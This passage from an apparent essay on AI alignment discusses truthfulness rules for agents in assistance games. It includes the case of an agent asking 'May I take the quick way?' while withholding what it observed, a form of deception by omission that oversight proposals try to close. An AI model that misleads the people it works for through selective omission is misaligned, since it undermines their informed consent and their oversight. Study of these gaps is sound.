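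Nayebi's requirement to tell the truth is easier to state, but it requires only that everything the agent says is true. An agent could ask "May I take the quick way?" without saying anything false, even if it left out what it had observed. A rule that the agent must also pass on its observations would close this gap but make its questions longer. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people to judge only short, simple actions, which leaves less room for misunderstanding, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the task.

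All of these remedies assume that the person has a settled preference for the question to reveal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some values cannot be measured against each other, the single "true" utility function that agents in assistance games try to estimate does not exist. An owner who has never weighed a clean carpet against a quick robot may form a preference only when the robot asks, and the wording of the question could help create it.
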